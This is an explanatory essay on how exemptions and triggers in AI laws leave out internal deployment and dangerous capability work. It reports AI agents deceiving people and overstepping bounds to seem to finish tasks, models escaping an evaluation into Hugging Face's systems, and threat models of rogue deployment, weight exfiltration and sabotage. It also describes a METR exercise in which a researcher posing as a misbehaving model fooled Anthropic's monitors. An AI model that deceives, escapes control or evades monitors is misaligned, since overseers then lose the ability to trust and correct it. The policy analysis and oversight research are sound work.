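# Research, training and internal-use exemptions in AI law, and the dangerous capability work they leave out

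## What the exemptions are and what happens under them

Laws on AI and data often apply only once a company sells a model, releases it or offers it to the public. Many also exempt scientific research, model training, or a company's use of its own systems. An exemption is a provision that takes an activity, a body or a purpose out of a law that would otherwise cover it. Statutes and commentaries also call this an "exclusion", "exception" or "carve-out".

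These provisions matter in AI because the few companies that train the most capable models do much of their hazardous work before releasing anything to customers. This includes dangerous capability work, which means training, testing or using a model in ways that create or draw out abilities that could cause mass harm, such as advanced hacking or help with weapons. Whether a law covers this work depends on a few words about when duties begin and who must meet them.

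### Triggers and exemptions

A law's trigger is the event at which its duties begin, such as the start of a large training run, the first use of a model inside the company, its release, or an offer to the public. If the duties begin at release, the law doesn't need a research exemption to avoid covering a training run. If they begin at training, the law would cover university laboratories as well as companies unless it exempted them or applied only above a certain size. A statute whose trigger comes late enough can therefore leave out more than one with many exemptions, even if it has no exemptions itself.

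Some AI laws impose duties only when a model is released, a timing that comes from product law. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace it to three inherited assumptions: that development ends before deployment starts, that harm comes from use outside the company, and that duties should begin when a product enters the market. These assumptions suit a simple product such as a kettle, but they suit an AI model less well if employees use it for months before any customer does and it keeps changing during that time.

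Exemptions come in five kinds, according to what the drafters look at:

- Purpose. Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act leaves out systems and models that a developer made and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and development.
- Stage. Article 2(8) of the same Act leaves out research, testing and development before anyone places the model on the market (first makes it available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity) or puts it into service (supplies it for first use to a customer, or for the provider's own use in the Union).
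- User. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a US federal bill of September 2025, enforcement would begin only when a company released a system externally, on Kwon and Casper's reading. A system that served only its maker would face none, whatever its abilities.
- Body. The New York legislature, in the version of its RAISE Act that it passed in June 2025, left out accredited colleges and universities so far as they engage in academic research.
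- Input. The EU's copyright directive of 2019 lets anyone with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis of large bodies of works or data, unless the rightsholder has reserved that use. Developers argue that much AI training falls under this heading.

A stage exemption ends at an event that outsiders can sometimes see, but a purpose exemption depends on intent, and a company can turn a research model into a working tool without any visible event. An exemption for training data is unrelated to how dangerous the resulting model is. The boundaries of the exemptions are also unsettled. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats as an open question whether the Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

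### From training run to release

A frontier model begins with a training run, a long computation on a large cluster of chips. Laws measure the run in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and use the total as a rough measure of the model's power. The run adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scored well. By then the model may already be acting as an agent, writing and running code, calling other software, and working through a task for hours.

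A company saves intermediate versions of a model during training, and its staff start using some of them before training is finished. Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Pistillo quotes, that it deployed several snapshots for provisional internal use throughout late-stage training.

Developers also test models for dangerous abilities before release. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 7 August 2026 the company confined its Astra model to higher-security research environments because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking ability. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described Astra as "upcoming". By 1 September, OpenAI had rated Astra its first model at the Critical level, according to its *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, a model at that level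 can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra had this ability, and OpenAI was restricting the model because of it, before any rule triggered by release could have applied.

Use by staff, usually called internal deployment, means that a company puts its own model to work without giving outsiders access. This step varies in length more than the others. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it in 2023, according to the company's system card, cited by Pistillo. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. A company may also keep a model internal permanently.

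Some models then pass through a stage of limited access. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were using Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws ahead of its public release, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) relates. Whether that counts as release depends on the trigger:

| Step | If duties begin at release to the public | If duties begin at first supply to a customer | If duties begin at internal use |
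|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Intermediate versions | Outside | Outside | Covered once staff put them to work |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Outside | Outside | Unclear, since a test may not count as use |
| Use by staff | Outside | Outside | Covered |
| Limited access for partners | Outside | Covered if a partner counts as a customer | Covered |
| Release | Covered | Covered | Covered |

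### Why the early steps can be dangerous

Stix and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that because the most advanced AI systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, internal deployment is a main source of both the benefits and the risks. Their institute, Apollo Research, called the governance of these systems a "critical blind spot".

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, written for METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems for dangerous abilities, Chan (2025) argued against relying on tests before release. An AI agent in internal use could try to sabotage research, copy its own weights out of the company's hardware, or win human supporters by persuasion or coercion. It could do some of this during training, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent any of it. Chan argued that secrecy makes this worse, because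 the public bears a risk it neither knows about nor agreed to. Researchers who handle dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result, and Chan wanted the same for developers of AI that could automate AI research or help build advanced bioweapons.

Theft is a risk even if the AI doesn't misbehave. Weights are files, and a copy works as well as the original. A thief who takes them before release gets the model without the filters and usage limits that a company puts around a public product, perhaps before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

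Staff can also misuse a model, and they are better placed to do so than customers, who reach it through a metered and logged interface. Kwon and Casper point out that employees can sometimes change a model's standing instructions, alter its behavioural guidelines or connect it to other tools, so one person with the right permissions could make it cause harm, deliberately or through a badly written prompt. Developers also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, because refusals interfere with research. Internal systems may have permissions that no outside user would get, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs.

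The danger of agents acting on outside systems was mostly a forecast when Chan wrote. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in July 2026 its models got out of an internal evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company was running the models with reduced safeguards to test their full hacking ability.

METR had already looked for the conditions of such an event in its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. It had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. According to the summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden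 a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish, or to seem to finish, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious steps to gain lasting power. To test safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very difficult to defeat the monitors this way, because they have to do their hard thinking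 in writing.

### AI systems that do AI research

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce later AI systems. Pistillo summarises the worry that, as models take a growing part in designing their successors, their abilities could grow explosively and people could lose the means to understand, audit or control the result. All of this can happen without a release, which is awkward for the law. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment, because what a company does internally with its best model determines which products exist later and how soon.

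OpenAI has published the most direct figures on how far this has gone. For its September report, it used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and it dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. The success rate rose between January and July, but over the last six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

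The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used an updated method and counted completion without human intervention. The results appear in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

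Between August and mid-October, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. These are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so the 46% figure does not mean that agents do 46% of the research. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due only to greater ability. High-level planning made up a minimal part of agents' output in the September data, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company's view that "humans are still central to AI development".

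METR, an outside group, studied Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal test results, training data and interviews. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's index of checkable tasks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but it had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. Progress on vaguer, less checkable work may be quite different.

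METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic could decline METR's requests and redact non-public information, and that it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could speed up other developers. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could raise that doubt only because Anthropic had given it access.

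### The case for leaving research alone

Most AI research endangers no one. A doctoral student who trains a small model to read X-rays or classify galaxies poses no risk of mass harm. Requiring a report on every such project would take a great deal of time and give regulators almost no useful information.

Safety research has a stronger claim to an exemption, since it needs dangerous models to study. Testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses every request about hacking, which is why OpenAI lowered the safeguards in its July tests. Banning such versions would leave developers and outside testers guessing at what a model can do. OpenAI adds that an automated AI researcher could work on alignment and build defences. These benefits are a better reason to permit dangerous capability work than to exempt it from rules on security or incident reports, because a stolen or escaped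 model is equally dangerous whatever its developers hoped to learn from it.

Duties that begin at training also impose costs on a team before it has any income, and a large company can absorb those costs more easily than a start-up. Thresholds based on training compute partly address this, because very few small teams come near them. US state laws on frontier developers usually start at 10^26 FLOP, and the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk, its term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, above 10^25. Maheshwari and colleagues propose reducing the burden further by generally limiting reports on internal use to a developer's most capable or riskiest internal model.

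OpenAI's experience with Astra gives one measure of how early controls affect a large company. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed. Other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed, so the total hardly changed. A start-up with only one model could not have reassigned its chips in this way.

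A harder problem is deciding when to assess an internal model. Kwon and Casper observe that internal models change continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates that products have. If companies had to reassess after every change, they would never finish, while a duty limited to "material" changes leaves them to decide which changes are material.

Some developers now accept duties well before release. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

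## The EU AI Act's exclusions for research, development and internal use

The EU AI Act already sets duties for the most capable models, but these apply mainly to models that a company markets. The Union adopted the Act in 2024. Parts of it apply now, and it takes full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The Act regulates both AI models and AI systems. A model is a trained network, and a system combines one or more models with components that let them do something, such as a chat window, a file store or a terminal for running code. The company that develops and supplies a model or system is its provider, and whoever uses a system in their work is its deployer. A company that uses its own system can be both.

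Most arguments about internal use depend on the distinction between AI systems and AI models, because the Act's scope is wider for systems, while its main duties for frontier developers concern models. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, to evaluate any model with systemic risk, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

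The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Holistic AI's online edition of the law, *EU AI Act*, the amendment changed 36 articles and added six. The wording of the research exclusions stayed the same. The amended text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* matches what Pistillo quoted before the amendment.

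### What the articles leave out

The Article 2(6) exclusion, which extends to the output of a system or model, has two conditions. The maker must have built the system or model specifically for scientific research, and such research must be the "sole purpose" of putting it into service. If a laboratory builds a small model to study how networks store facts, and uses it for nothing else, the Act doesn't apply. If a company builds a general assistant that its scientists share with the sales team, the exclusion is unavailable, because the assistant has other purposes. Recital 25 confirms that any other system stays under the Act even when people use it for research. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and explain its aims.)

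The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo takes two signs of scientific research from the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes a similar contrast. The work is done at laboratory scale under controlled conditions, and its purpose is something other than developing a product. Models that researchers train to misbehave, so they can study the failure, would usually show both signs, as would models for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes internally. Improving a reinforcement learning pipeline or getting more computation out of each chip would be product-oriented.

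Neither scale nor purpose reliably identifies scientific research. The Large Hadron Collider is plainly a scientific project, but it is very large. Purpose is hard to judge when a finding from basic research, such as a new way for networks to learn, becomes the basis of the next commercial model. But an agent whose job is to design its company's next product does product-oriented research on almost any reading, so Article 2(6) shouldn't exempt that agent.

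The phrase "AI systems or AI models" may also leave a loophole, which Pistillo treats as unsettled. A company could put a general-purpose model that it didn't build for science inside a system that it built only for science. If only one of the two has to qualify for the exclusion, the company could run a very capable model inside an exempt system.

Article 2(8) excludes work done on a system or model before it reaches the market or enters service, though other EU law still applies to that work. The purpose of the work doesn't matter, since Recital 25 extends the exclusion to product-oriented research. Article 2(8) therefore covers work on a model, such as training it, whereas Article 2(6) covers the use of a model in research.

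Pistillo finds it unclear how much of the development process Article 2(8) covers. It could cover everything from the first small experiments to the last round of safety training, or only part of that. The uncertainty matters more because use can begin before training ends. Anthropic's staff, for example, used snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training. A company could describe such a period as either development or use of the model.

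The Article 2(8) exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which Article 3(57) defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system conforms to the Act. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025) describes this exception as a limit on trials of high-risk systems, whose developers need either a formal testing plan or a supervised trial scheme called a regulatory sandbox. The definition fits a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients, but not a test of hacking ability on a simulated network, run to find out how dangerous a model is.

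The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) contains a third exclusion, for models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Such a model isn't yet legally a general-purpose AI model, however capable it is, so the duties that depend on that term don't apply to it. Recital 97 has a narrower version, which excludes a model only if research, development and prototyping are its sole purpose. If staff used an unreleased model mostly for experiments but also to draft contracts, the recital's version wouldn't exclude it, but the article's wording is less clear.

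Recital 109 is wider than Article 2(6), which it accompanies. The recital would exempt people who "develop or use" models for scientific research from the duties of model providers, whereas the article applies only if the maker both built the model and put it into service for science. Pistillo argues that the article must prevail because the EU's Court of Justice doesn't allow a recital to override the law's provisions.

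### The case for covering internal use

No provision of the Act refers to internal deployment by name. The argument that the Act covers it anyway combines several provisions, and in Pistillo's account it runs as follows:

1. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to any provider, European or foreign, that puts an AI system into service in the Union.
2. Under Article 3(11), putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". The provider decides what the intended purpose is, so writing code for the company's own researchers can be one.
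3. Staff rarely use a bare model. To do useful work, the model needs an interface, data, tools and permissions, and with these it forms part of a system.
4. Under Recital 97, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
5. The duties for models then apply, although the company has sold nothing.

The third step holds for nearly all the internal use that matters. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, one of Pistillo's examples, is a coding agent built around Gemini models. Google used it to improve its data centres, its chip designs and the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. A language model without the surrounding software could have suggested these changes but not tested them.

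Pistillo also considers a shorter argument, that internal use is itself placing on the market. Placing on the market requires a "commercial activity" but not payment. The Commission's general guide to EU product rules defines commercial activity as anything in a business context, and the EU's deforestation regulation expressly includes use in a trader's own business. If the AI Act uses the term the same way, a company places a model on the market by giving it to its own European staff. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

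The European Commission has given this wider reading some support. Its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission enforces the rules on these models through its AI Office, so a company that ignored its view would be taking a risk. The example can't cover every internal process, since Recital 97 exempts some of them.

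Another argument is that the Act would be inconsistent if it covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, because it would then reach a company's narrow, weaker models and leave out its strongest. The strongest models are often internal. According to METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which Pistillo cites, the companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones on average. However, the legislators may have accepted this result. Pistillo quotes a legal commentary that calls the duties for models a "light" version of the duties for systems, and on that view a narrower scope for models isn't absurd.

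Andrš (2026) concludes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act, and that companies can't assume in-house models are out of scope. Andrš wrote this after OpenAI reported that an internal-only research model had "the broadest confirmed role" in the July break-in at Hugging Face. Andrš also connects the question to AI systems that build new versions of themselves, since this often happens through internal deployment.

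### The case against

The opposing argument starts from Article 2(1)(a), which applies the Act to providers that market systems or put them into service, but lists only marketing for general-purpose models. Article 1 likewise describes the Act's rules for systems as covering marketing, putting into service and use, but its rules for models as covering only marketing. Article 3(11) defines putting into service only for systems. The legislators could have added models in any of these places. Pistillo suggests, while calling it speculation, that they saw no need because a model in use would nearly always be part of a system.

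Under Recital 97, the duties for models should apply once the provider has placed the model on the market. They should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A model that summarises a company's meeting notes would clearly be exempt. A model that screens job applicants would not be, because it affects their rights. A model that writes the code that keeps a public chatbot running may well be essential to a service, in which case the duties would still apply.

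It's harder to say whether a model that designs its successor is essential to a product. The company could argue that the successor doesn't exist yet and that people could have designed it more slowly. A regulator could answer that, when agents do much of the engineering, the company couldn't offer the next model on schedule without them. The recital doesn't specify how necessary a process must be or whether a future product counts.

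This dispute may not matter for the largest models, because Recital 97 also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, given the harm they could do. The exemption for internal processes would then help a company with a modest general-purpose model but not one with a frontier model. Lawyers for a frontier developer would reply that the "relevant" obligations are those in the articles, which apply to models placed on the market.

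Both sides therefore rely on recitals, which have limited force. In *Casa Fleischhandels*, a 1989 judgment that Pistillo cites, the Court of Justice held that a recital can help to interpret a legal rule but can't be a rule itself. This weakens both the fourth step in the argument for coverage, that a model inside an internal system counts as marketed, and the exemption for purely internal processes, because neither appears in any article. If a court set the recitals aside, the text of Article 2(1)(a) would favour the companies. A court is more likely to use them to interpret "placing on the market", since they plainly bear on that phrase.

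Recital 97's rule about building a model into a system applies to providers of general-purpose AI models, but Article 3(63) excludes models still in use for research and development from that definition. A developer could therefore argue that the rule never starts to apply. One answer is that the exclusion covers a model only while people are still developing it, and ends when the model starts work as a tool. The wording permits this reading but doesn't require it, and the recitals don't settle the question. A model that automates AI research is literally "used for research", so the exclusion best fits the internal use that causes the most concern.

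Law firms' published summaries don't settle the matter. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* fits the narrower reading, because its examples of marketing a model are channels that reach people outside the company, such as programming interfaces, public downloads, cloud services, chatbots and mobile apps. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Braun, Vallery and colleagues, 2025) describes model providers as companies that intend to market their models or put them into service, which is wider than the text of Article 2(1)(a). In September 2026, Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act provider briefing* still described many of the issues most important to providers as unclear.

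The argument for coverage looks somewhat better for a frontier model that staff in Europe use every day. Recital 97's rule on systems and its sentence on systemic risk both support it, and the enforcing authority has accepted that some internal use can amount to marketing. The argument is much weaker if a company's staff use the model only in the United States, because a company's own use counts under Article 3(11) only if it is "in the Union". Pistillo notes that it is still unclear what this phrase means. Read plainly, it implies that a developer could keep an internal system out of the Act by denying its European offices access.

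### Designed in California, used in Paris

Suppose a company trains a large model in California and builds it into a coding agent. Researchers there use the agent to design the company's next model. They share the agent's results, such as code and experimental findings, with colleagues in Paris. The company never releases the first model.

| Event | Main provision | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
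| The company trains the model in California | Article 2(8) | Outside the Act |
| Researchers in California use the agent | Article 3(11) | Outside, since the use isn't in the Union |
| Colleagues in Paris work with its results | Article 2(1)(c) | The system arguably falls under the Act, but the model probably doesn't |
| Colleagues in Paris log in to the agent | Article 3(11) and Recital 97 | The system falls under the Act, and so does the model if courts follow the recital |
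| The company sells the successor in the EU | Article 2(1)(a) | The successor falls under the model duties |

Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the Union use their system's output. Recital 12 counts predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as output, which seems to include code. Pistillo gives almost exactly this case as an example of what the provision could cover. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis, likewise says that sharing output with staff in the EU could make the Act apply.

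But the company might have few obligations as a result. Article 2(1)(c) applies to systems, and the heavy duties for systems apply to high-risk ones. Wernick and Meding's list of these includes safety parts of regulated products and systems for areas such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and migration. An agent that designs neural networks isn't on the list. The duties that would matter here, on systemic risk and security, apply to the model, and sharing its output with Paris doesn't place the model on the Union market.

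Even the Act's coverage of the system could be disputed. If a researcher in California reads the agent's findings, checks them and writes a memo for Paris, the memo may not count as the output of an AI system. A court would have to decide how much human work is enough for that.

If the engineers in Paris use the agent themselves, the company has supplied a system for its own use in the Union, and it can make the full argument from Recital 97. But in both versions the weights sit on the same servers in California, and the agent can do the same damage there if it misbehaves or someone steals it.

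### Access for chosen partners

Many companies first give a new model to a small group of partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The Act has no separate category for limited releases, and its definition of placing a model on the market sets no minimum number of customers. If a bank in Frankfurt gets the model through an API to look for flaws in its software, the developer has probably placed the model on the market, even if it calls the release a preview.

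The same arrangement with a bank in New York would usually fall outside the Act, because neither the supply nor the use is in the Union. If the bank's staff in Frankfurt then used the results, only the provision on output would apply, with the same limits as in the Paris example.

Partners who only study the model are a harder case. A safety institute that tests it for two weeks and reports back to the developer is taking part in development, which Article 2(8) excludes from the Act before the model is marketed. On Wernick and Meding's reading, Article 2(6) can also cover direct use by a research collaborator if the system exists only for scientific research. A frontier model built for sale wouldn't meet that condition. A partner that reports bugs to the developer but also relies on the model in its daily business falls between the tester and the bank. The research exclusions fit such a partner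 poorly because it already gets commercial value from the model.

### What a company owes before release

Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company from what a provider must do before releasing a model on the market. The second question has a firmer answer. Article 52, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold for systemic risk. Companies plan their largest training runs well in advance, so this duty can arise before training ends.

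The Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary document from 2025 that several large developers have signed, contains most of the detail on how to comply with the Act's duties for models. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development before the model is marketed. Under Measure 4.2, they may continue to develop, supply or use a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. The Code's appendix lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk.

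These commitments seem to conflict with Article 2(8), under which the Act doesn't apply to development before marketing. One way to reconcile them is to treat the duty as taking effect at release but covering earlier conduct. A provider that markets a model must then be able to show that it managed the risks throughout development, so it has to start early. Wernick and Meding make a similar point about the Act as a whole, that in practice companies must plan for compliance during research and development. But the company controls whether the duty ever takes effect, and if it cancels the release, the law may never require it to account for how it developed the model.

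The Code's most informative document is the Model Report, in which a signatory gives the AI Office its risk assessment and the measures it has taken. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes how the signatory has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Under Measure 7.3, it also outlines how the signatory intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. This information is valuable to a regulator worried about AI R&D automation.

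The report's timing makes it less useful, because signatories prepare it for when they place a model on the market. The Code explains how to meet the Act's duties but can't extend them, and the Act's duties for models depend on a model being placed on the market. Under the Code, a signatory that used a model internally for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, would be managing risk throughout that time but could wait until near the end to give the AI Office its full report. It would owe a report on a model it kept in-house permanently only if the argument for covering internal use succeeded.

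In the California example, the AI Office might learn about the first model from the report on its successor. By then the first model would have finished its work, and any theft or escape during that work would have happened months earlier.

### The complaint from academic researchers

Some academics worry that the Act's research exclusions are too narrow, while safety researchers worry that the Act leaves out too much. Wernick and Meding argue that ordinary scientific practice can bring researchers under the Act. Machine learning researchers commonly publish their code and models on GitHub and Hugging Face, and major conferences encourage this. Because the Act counts free supply as making available, uploading a model can amount to placing it on the market. A demonstration on a laboratory's website can turn the model into a system.

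On their reading, Article 2(6) may not exempt a university that publishes a model, because it protects putting a system or model into service for research and doesn't clearly extend to publishing one. The university could argue that publication is part of science, since other researchers need the model to check the result. A strict reader could answer that the research ended before the upload. Article 2(8) doesn't help either, because it stops applying once the model is placed on the market. Article 2(12) excludes open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules.

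Wernick and Meding cite maximum fines of €35 million for prohibited practices and €15 million for breaches of the high-risk rules, and they note that universities can be fined. They trace the problem to the drafting. Nobody reviewed the proposed law's effect on academic research, and the research exclusions were added only during the legislative process, after critics pointed out that earlier drafts had none.

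The number of researchers who face this risk is less certain. Under the Commission's guidelines, 10^23 FLOP of training is a rough indication that a model is general-purpose. Few university projects come near that, but large research collaborations can, and Wernick and Meding mention one collaboration's model, Bloom, as one that might count. The high-risk rules have no computing threshold, so a small team that publishes a system for grading students or sorting job applications is more exposed. The "commercial activity" requirement gives the team a defence, because a university that publishes a model to support a paper isn't obviously doing business. But under the Commission's guide to product rules, this question is decided case by case for non-profit bodies, so the team can't be sure of the answer in advance.

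Michèle Finck's 2025 article *In Search of the Lost Research Exemption*, which Pistillo cites, compares the Act with EU privacy law. A recital of the privacy regulation gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes applied and privately funded work. Adopting that meaning for Article 2(6) would help universities, but a frontier company could also claim that its work on the next model is applied, privately funded research. Only the words "specifically" and "sole purpose" would limit that claim. Wernick and Meding accept that an overly generous reading would weaken the Act's duties for companies. They want rules specific to publication, which would help academics without exempting commercial development.

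Oddly, a doctoral student who uploads a model so that others can check a result triggers the present rules, while a company that keeps a far more capable model on its own servers in California may not. Publishing a model creates its own risks, because nobody can recall it once others have copied it, but these risks are small for most academic models.

Clearer guidance could reduce both problems. *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, on the Commission's Interoperable Europe website, lists guidance for 2026 on high-risk systems, transparency and incident reports, and records that stakeholders have also asked for clarification of the research exclusions. The Commission's statement, included in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, names Articles 2(6) and 2(8) and gives pre-clinical research and product development as areas of concern. Guidance written for these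 medical examples might not answer the question about frontier developers. No guidelines on the research exclusions appear to have come out by early December 2026.

Enforcement may bring an answer sooner. The AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Office also presented a review of incidents and AI R&D automation to the Act's advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the Office demands documents about a model that no customer has used, the developer will have to either comply or argue that the Act doesn't apply.

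## California, New York and Illinois: state laws that name internal use

Unlike the EU, three US states explicitly mention a developer's use of its own models in their AI statutes. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as using the same core template, so most questions about how they treat internal use depend on the California text. That text is scaled back from an earlier bill whose duties began before training.

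### SB 1047 and its limited duty exemption

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The June version covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a computing cost above $100 million, along with heavily fine-tuned versions of them. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down the training run and every copy under its control, and adopt a written safety protocol that specified its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, according to a legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024).

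A second set of duties would have applied before the developer used the model or offered it to the public. The developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and add reasonable safeguards. From 2028 it would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor. Keeping the model in-house wouldn't have avoided these duties, because use alone would have triggered them. The version that the legislature passed in August 2024 added an exemption for use exclusively to train the model, evaluate it or comply with the law.

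Earlier drafts had offered a "limited duty exemption" from most of the bill to a developer that concluded, before training, that it could reasonably rule out hazardous abilities in the finished model, with a margin for later modifications. Start-ups and open-source developers objected that nobody can reliably predict what a large model will be able to do before it is trained. They also feared being punished for a wrong prediction, because a developer had to certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury. An early draft, the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), expressly widened the scope of that crime.

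The exemption was also weak as a safety measure. It let a company judge its own model when the company knew least about it, so a careless or overconfident developer would have escaped the duties meant to catch its mistake. Committee amendments in June 2024 removed the exemption. Every model above the threshold then carried the same duties, and the $100 million training-cost floor protected small developers instead. Outsiders can estimate what a training run cost, but they can't check a prediction about a model that doesn't exist yet.

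Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that its focus on the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", according to the veto message quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. He then convened the group of experts that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on that report.

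SB 53 lost most of its verification requirements before it passed. In July 2025 the bill still required yearly third-party audits from 2030, according to the same committee's first analysis, but the final law requires none. The committee's September analysis describes a last round of changes that removed assessments of internal use from public disclosure, narrowed the incidents that companies must report, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

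### Whom SB 53 covers, and what waits for deployment

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP or has begun a run intended to pass that amount. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company is therefore covered when it starts training, even if it has no customers. However, most of the duties apply only to a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

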